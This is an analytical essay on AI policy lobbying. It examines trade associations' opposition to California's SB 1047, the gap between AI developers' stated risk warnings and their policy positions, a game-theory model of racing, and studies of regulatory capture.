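In August 2024 eight organizations signed a joint letter, published by NetChoice (2024), asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. The signatories were NetChoice, Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Engine, the Context Fund, the R Street Institute and TechFreedom. They included think tanks and regional business groups as well as technology associations. TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce did not sign.

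The eight groups made three main arguments:

- The bill regulated the development of models when it should have punished people who misused them.
- The catastrophes it aimed to prevent were "entirely theoretical", since nobody had yet used such a model to cause mass casualties.
- Its costs were real, because developers couldn't be sure which models it covered. The $100 million threshold depended on the average market price of cloud computing, and large customers negotiate their own prices.

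The groups' complaint about prices was a fair technical point, but their argument about risk was much weaker. They supported it with a study that concluded that language models can't learn new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. But a model doesn't need to learn independently to help someone build a weapon, one of the main dangers the bill addressed. The bill also covered only models trained with more computing power than any known model had used, so research on earlier models could not show that the new ones would be safe.

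Google and Meta had ties to the associations that signed the letter. Both companies had also objected to the bill themselves, in statements that only partly match the letter.

| Argument in the letter | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harms are theoretical | Conflicts: Demis Hassabis signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Google had adopted a safety framework for its own models | Closer: Yann LeCun dismissed fears of extinction |
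| The bill would hurt California's technology industry | Agrees: Google warned that the state would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI | Agrees: Meta reportedly gave a similar warning |
| The law should punish misuse, not regulate development | Partly agrees: in 2023 Google wanted existing agencies to regulate AI in their own sectors | Partly agrees: Meta objected to the duties on developers who release models openly |

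Google could therefore benefit from an argument that would have been awkward for it to make. If Google had told Newsom that catastrophic risks were entirely theoretical, reporters could have asked why the head of its AI laboratory had compared them to nuclear war. Because NetChoice and Chamber of Progress made the argument instead, Google didn't have to answer that question. Nothing in the letter shows that Google requested or approved the passage, but Google isn't known to have publicly disowned it.

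Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed with the associations' letter on the central point, and the letter gave legislators no sign that leading developers took the danger seriously. Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse might be only one to three years away. OpenAI's Jason Kwon opposed the bill but accepted the aim of developing frontier models safely.

### The associations' defense

Trade associations answer that they speak for an industry and not for its biggest members. Chamber of Progress routinely says in its letters that corporate partners fund its work but have no vote or veto over its positions. Small companies often can't afford a lobbyist, and an association may be their only way to tell legislators how a bill would affect them. Nor can anyone reasonably expect an organization with dozens of members to take a position that suits all of them.

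This is a good reason not to attribute every sentence in an association's letter to Google. Members still have some influence, because a partner without a veto can stop paying. Some also have a seat on the board, as Nvidia did at the Semiconductor Industry Association during the dispute over chip tracking.

Trade associations may also lean toward opposition because they speak for many members. Suppose one company would accept only audits, a second only liability, and a third neither. They couldn't agree on a safety bill to support, but all three could sign a letter calling a pending bill vague. An association can therefore oppose bill after bill even when most of its members would accept some form of regulation.

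A company that disagrees with its trade association can say so while legislators are still deciding. Google and Meta could have told Newsom that they opposed SB 1047 but did not consider catastrophic risks theoretical. This would not have weakened their case against the bill, and it would have kept people from mistaking the associations' claim for the industry's view.

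## Explanations for the gap between stated risks and policy positions

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. A year later, two trade associations with ties to Google told Governor Newsom that catastrophic AI risks were "entirely theoretical". Such mismatches don't prove that the companies are insincere, because someone can fear a danger and still oppose a particular law against it, for example if they think the law wouldn't work.

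### Which positions conflict

A company contradicts its own warning if it rejects a bill that addresses the danger it described and proposes no comparable alternative. It also contradicts itself if it asks for weaker regulation in private than in public. Only some of the examples critics cite meet either standard.

| What the company or its leader said | Position on policy | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|
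| Altman asked for a licensing agency in 2023 | In 2025 he called a "heavy handed" prior approval process "disastrous" | Yes, because his own plan required prior approval and he offered no lighter version |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework asked the government to set standards for evaluators | Its draft bill let evaluators certify themselves | Yes |
| OpenAI endorsed the aim of safe frontier development in 2024 | It opposed SB 1047 and asked for federal rules instead | Largely, because it named no federal bill with similar duties |
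| Amodei thought in 2024 that serious misuse could be one to three years away | Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to act mostly after harm | Partly, though nobody yet knew which precautions worked |
| Hassabis signed the extinction statement | Google opposed SB 1047 | Not necessarily, since the statement endorses no law and Google objected to the bill's effect on California |
| Meta's chief AI scientist dismissed fears of extinction | Meta opposed SB 1047 | No |

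There is little gap between Meta's stated view of the risk and its policy positions, whether or not that view is right. The explanations that follow matter mainly for OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Warnings as advertising

A developer that calls its product dangerous also tells investors that it is powerful. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argued that governments and corporations dominated the "hype" about safety, and that this hype could make harmful AI look safe. Karpf accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but pointed out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion.

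If warnings about AI risk are advertising, companies should be expected to issue them freely and abandon them when standing by them would cost money. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 fits that prediction, but Anthropic's costly refusal of the Pentagon's terms does not. Anthropic's decision to withhold the Mythos model could count for or against the advertising explanation, since it publicized the model's capabilities but also gave up sales.

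Amodei's record also weakens the claim that companies invented the danger to sell products, because he was working on AI risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. A sincere warning can still be good advertising, so commercial benefit may explain why companies publicize their fears, but not where the fears came from.

### Regulation that burdens rivals

David Sacks accused Anthropic of frightening legislators into writing rules that only rich companies could afford. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* made a similar charge after Amodei opposed the moratorium on state laws. The think tank R Street applies the older "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after two groups that wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers to reduce competition. R Street casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which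 would make any developer that profits from safety rules a bootlegger.

Under this theory, large developers would seek costly duties that also apply to smaller competitors. Altman's licensing plan partly fits, since a startup would have needed a license at about the point where it threatened OpenAI. Anthropic's proposals fit less well. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as above the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework, and all of them can afford compliance staff.

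Rules can still hurt a large rival that has been less careful. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a big company may want its existing practices written into law because its competitors would then have to catch up while it avoids new costs. Anthropic described something similar when it endorsed California's SB 53, saying the law would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. But a company that sincerely wanted everyone to be careful would support the same law. Telling the two motives apart would require seeing how the company responds to a rule that burdens it more than its rivals.

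Only three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One doubted that developers wanted to do this, because they had yet to turn their products into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, given Anthropic's revenue. Another, an economist, thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant because the cost of training a model, which could reach a billion dollars, already kept most newcomers out.

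The theory that AI developers want regulation as a barrier to competition explains their support for regulation much better than their opposition to it. If OpenAI wanted rules for that purpose, it had little reason to drop its support for licensing or seek relief from state laws.

### A race that nobody can leave alone

Amodei argues that developers need to coordinate on slowing down, and that some of this coordination needs government support. This is a collective-action problem, in which each company would prefer that everyone be careful but loses out if it alone is careful.

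Suppose two companies compete for a market worth $100 billion. If they move at the same speed, they split it equally. If one races while the other is careful, the racer gets $80 billion and the careful company $20 billion. Each company that races also adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the whole market. A lone racer can therefore expect 80 percent of $80 billion, or $64 billion. If both race, each can expect 60 percent of $50 billion, or $30 billion.

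| Expected earnings, in billions of dollars | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| A races | A 64, B 16 | A 30, B 30 |

A earns more by racing, whatever B does. If B is careful, A earns $64 billion by racing and $50 billion by being careful. If B races, A earns $30 billion by racing and $16 billion by being careful. B faces the same choice, so both race and expect $30 billion each, although each could have had $50 billion if both had been careful.

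A law that made both companies careful would raise each one's expected earnings by $20 billion, so each should support the law as long as complying costs less than that. The collective-action explanation therefore accounts for a company's refusal to slow down alone, but it predicts that companies will support binding rules. A company's opposition to such rules counts against the explanation.

A company in this game would oppose the law only if something in the example changed:

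- It thinks the danger is small. If each racer adds only 2 percentage points of risk, two racers expect $48 billion each, so a law that costs each company more than $2 billion isn't worth having.
- It expects to win. A company that would capture $90 billion of the market even if both raced could expect $54 billion, more than its equal share under the law.
- The law leaves out an important competitor, such as a Chinese developer.

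Altman gave a version of the third reason in 2025. It is a serious objection to rules that would cause long delays, but a much weaker one to incident reports or published safety plans, which take little time.

The first reason implies that a company's position on a binding rule is some evidence of how much danger it expects. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two companies that always choose safety earn an average of 59 points each. Two that always choose the unsafe option earn 68 points multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Both companies therefore do better on average when both choose the unsafe option, unless the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 percent. A company that privately put the risk at 5 percent would have no financial reason to want a rule that made every company choose safety.

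Companies that can watch and respond to each other may avoid a race even without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or mutual restraint can last. When the risk is high enough, permanent racing stops making sense for either firm, because a disaster would also end its profits.

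This weakens the argument of a developer that says the danger is enormous but competition leaves it no choice. Real companies have a stronger argument than those in the model, because there are more than two of them and they disagree about the risk. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. That supports Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies.

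It also matters which companies a rule covers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both can improve safety and performance, because each company commits to doing its part. Weak standards that apply only to the company adapting the system can make the technology less safe. A developer that wanted binding rules to solve a collective-action problem should therefore accept duties on its own models. OpenAI and Microsoft instead asked the EU to put most of the burden on the companies that applied their models.

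Amodei separately explains why someone who fears AI would build it. He argues that a leading company can start a "race to the top" by showing that safer practices are possible. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He admits that leading also accelerates the whole field. Nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, so the net effect is very hard to test.

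### What can pass

A company may ask for weak rules because it thinks stronger ones have no chance of passing. Anthony Cimino gave this reason for the preemption clause in Anthropic's draft.

If this explanation is right, companies will ask for more regulation when politicians become more willing to regulate. OpenAI asked for voluntary cooperation in early 2025 and compulsory testing in June 2026. In between, Anthropic's Mythos model changed the debate. According to CSIS, the White House then considered making developers prove that their most capable models were safe before release, although it settled on a voluntary scheme.

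Political feasibility does not explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which California's legislature was ready to pass. Anthropic's draft is also harder to explain this way, because members of both parties had already introduced the stronger FRONTIER Act. That bill might never pass, however, so a weaker one could still be realistic. Mowshowitz accepts that a company need not circulate its ideal law, but objects that a weak draft can become the starting point for further compromise.

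Companies also help determine which laws can pass. A developer that lobbies against a proposed legal duty, or pays a trade association to do so, can't treat the duty's unpopularity as outside its control.

### Fear of arbitrary power

Hashim thought Anthropic wrote its draft bill to protect itself after its disputes with the Trump administration. He quoted Mowshowitz's harsher judgment that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

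A company with this fear would probably accept clear duties but resist giving officials wide discretion, and it would resist more after officials punished it. The draft's requirement that a court approve any order to block a model fits this pattern, but its reliance on self-certified evaluators does not.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Trump administration doesn't fully explain its position, because in July 2024, long before the quarrel, the company was already trying to limit state enforcement before harm occurs. OpenAI had much better relations with the White House, yet its 2026 blueprint gave the government no power to block a model. CSIS observes that industry prefers flexible frameworks that let companies make their own decisions. That preference could explain both cases, though the Pentagon dispute may have strengthened it at Anthropic.

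### Divided companies

Executives, lobbyists and investors may want different things. If this explains the contradictions, they should mostly occur between people at the same company. Two cases fit this pattern. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois audit law while its president was funding a network opposed to much state regulation, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft criticized the moratorium on state AI laws that the company's lobbyists reportedly supported.

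Anthropic's draft bill may fit too. Amodei later said he had never read it, but in October a company spokesperson had said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Only internal documents could show whether the policy staff misjudged what their chief executive wanted or he retreated from the text when it became embarrassing.

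Internal division can't explain Altman's reversal on licensing, since he argued for both positions himself. It is also a limited excuse, because a chief executive can usually stop employees from lobbying for something the company opposes.

Some critics consider executives' private beliefs almost irrelevant. *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli et al., 2025) argues that effective AI governance must confront capitalist interests instead of accommodating them. Profit clearly limits what companies will accept, but it doesn't fully determine their positions. OpenAI and Anthropic sell similar products to similar customers, yet they disagreed about SB 1047 and export controls.

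### A sincere change of mind

People are entitled to change their views when the facts change. If the change is sincere, it should follow new evidence, the evidence should support the new view, and the person should express that view to every audience.

Amodei's shift toward supporting government power to block models passes the first two tests. In 2024 he thought detailed rules were premature, and in 2026 he cited Mythos's hacking ability as the reason governments now needed that power. But the draft Anthropic produced soon afterward would have made the power hard to use, while he was warning that the danger was growing quickly.

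Altman's change is harder to justify, because DeepSeek's progress was new evidence about competition but not about the danger. OpenAI's return to supporting compulsory testing in 2026 could reflect growing alarm about the technology or a friendlier political climate. Both changed within a few months, so the public record isn't enough to separate their effects.

### Influence and regulatory capture

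Critics often call the whole pattern regulatory capture. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that is contrary to the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under that definition, a company's attempt to win favorable rules is not capture, and neither is its success if the result is good for the public.

Some scholars use the term "capture" more loosely. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a definition by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó that covers any process by which special interests affect state intervention. Under this definition, almost all successful lobbying counts as capture, including lobbying by safety groups. The article warns that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies control most of the resources, and officials depend on those companies for expertise.

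For their 2024 study, Wei and colleagues showed the experts in their 17 interviews a table of possible channels of influence, let them add others and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Besides agenda-setting and advocacy, experts named these channels:

| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Influence on academic research, for example through funding | 10 |
| Withholding or selectively releasing information | 9 |
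| The prestige of technology executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the news media | 7 |

These figures show the number of interviews in which a channel was identified as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The list may have prompted some answers, and the sample was small and not random. The study also looked only for harmful influence, so it can't show how the harm compares with the value of the useful advice companies gave.

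Most of the experts worried that industry would make regulation too weak, while popular accusations of capture often assume that large companies want too much regulation. Most of the experts did not think industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. They also named 14 goals for regulation, which makes it hard to agree on whether a given law serves the public.

In 2026, Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of their 27 mechanisms of influence in 100 news articles. The most common justification for industry's conduct, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

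The counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the 25 articles drawn from their own collection but 3 percent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Two people labeled each article separately. Before discussing their disagreements, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35.

The list of mechanisms is also broad. It includes breaking copyright law, which may harm the public without changing any policy. It also includes both exaggerating what AI can do and playing down its dangers, so the same tally could include Anthropic and Meta for opposite behavior. The researchers call capture an emergency but say they did not try to measure how much of it occurs.

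A critic who alleges regulatory capture in a particular case has to show that industry caused the outcome and that the public is worse off. Campaign Legal Center writes that corporations tend to get the policies they "bought and paid for", but the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. The cuts to New York's RAISE Act are a better candidate for capture because they removed duties that would probably have protected the public, though nobody has published evidence that a particular company caused the cuts.

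### The explanations compared

In the table, "fits" means the explanation predicts what the company did, and "against" means it predicts something else. "Unclear" marks cases where there isn't enough public evidence to tell, and a dash means the explanation makes no prediction. None of the seven explanations fits every case, and several can be true of the same company at once.

| Explanation | OpenAI drops licensing | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | OpenAI and Anthropic back Illinois audits | Anthropic's draft bill | Anthropic seeks tighter chip controls | Anthropic refuses Pentagon terms |
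|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings as advertising | Fits | Fits | Unclear | Fits | Unclear | Against |
| Burdening rivals | Against | Against | Unclear | Against | Fits | – |
| Collective action | Against | Against | Fits | Unclear | Unclear | Against |
| What can pass | Fits | Against | Fits | Unclear | Against | – |
| Fear of arbitrary power | Unclear | Unclear | Fits | Unclear | Against | – |
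| Divided companies | Against | Unclear | Fits | Unclear | – | – |
| Sincere change of mind | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Against | – | – |
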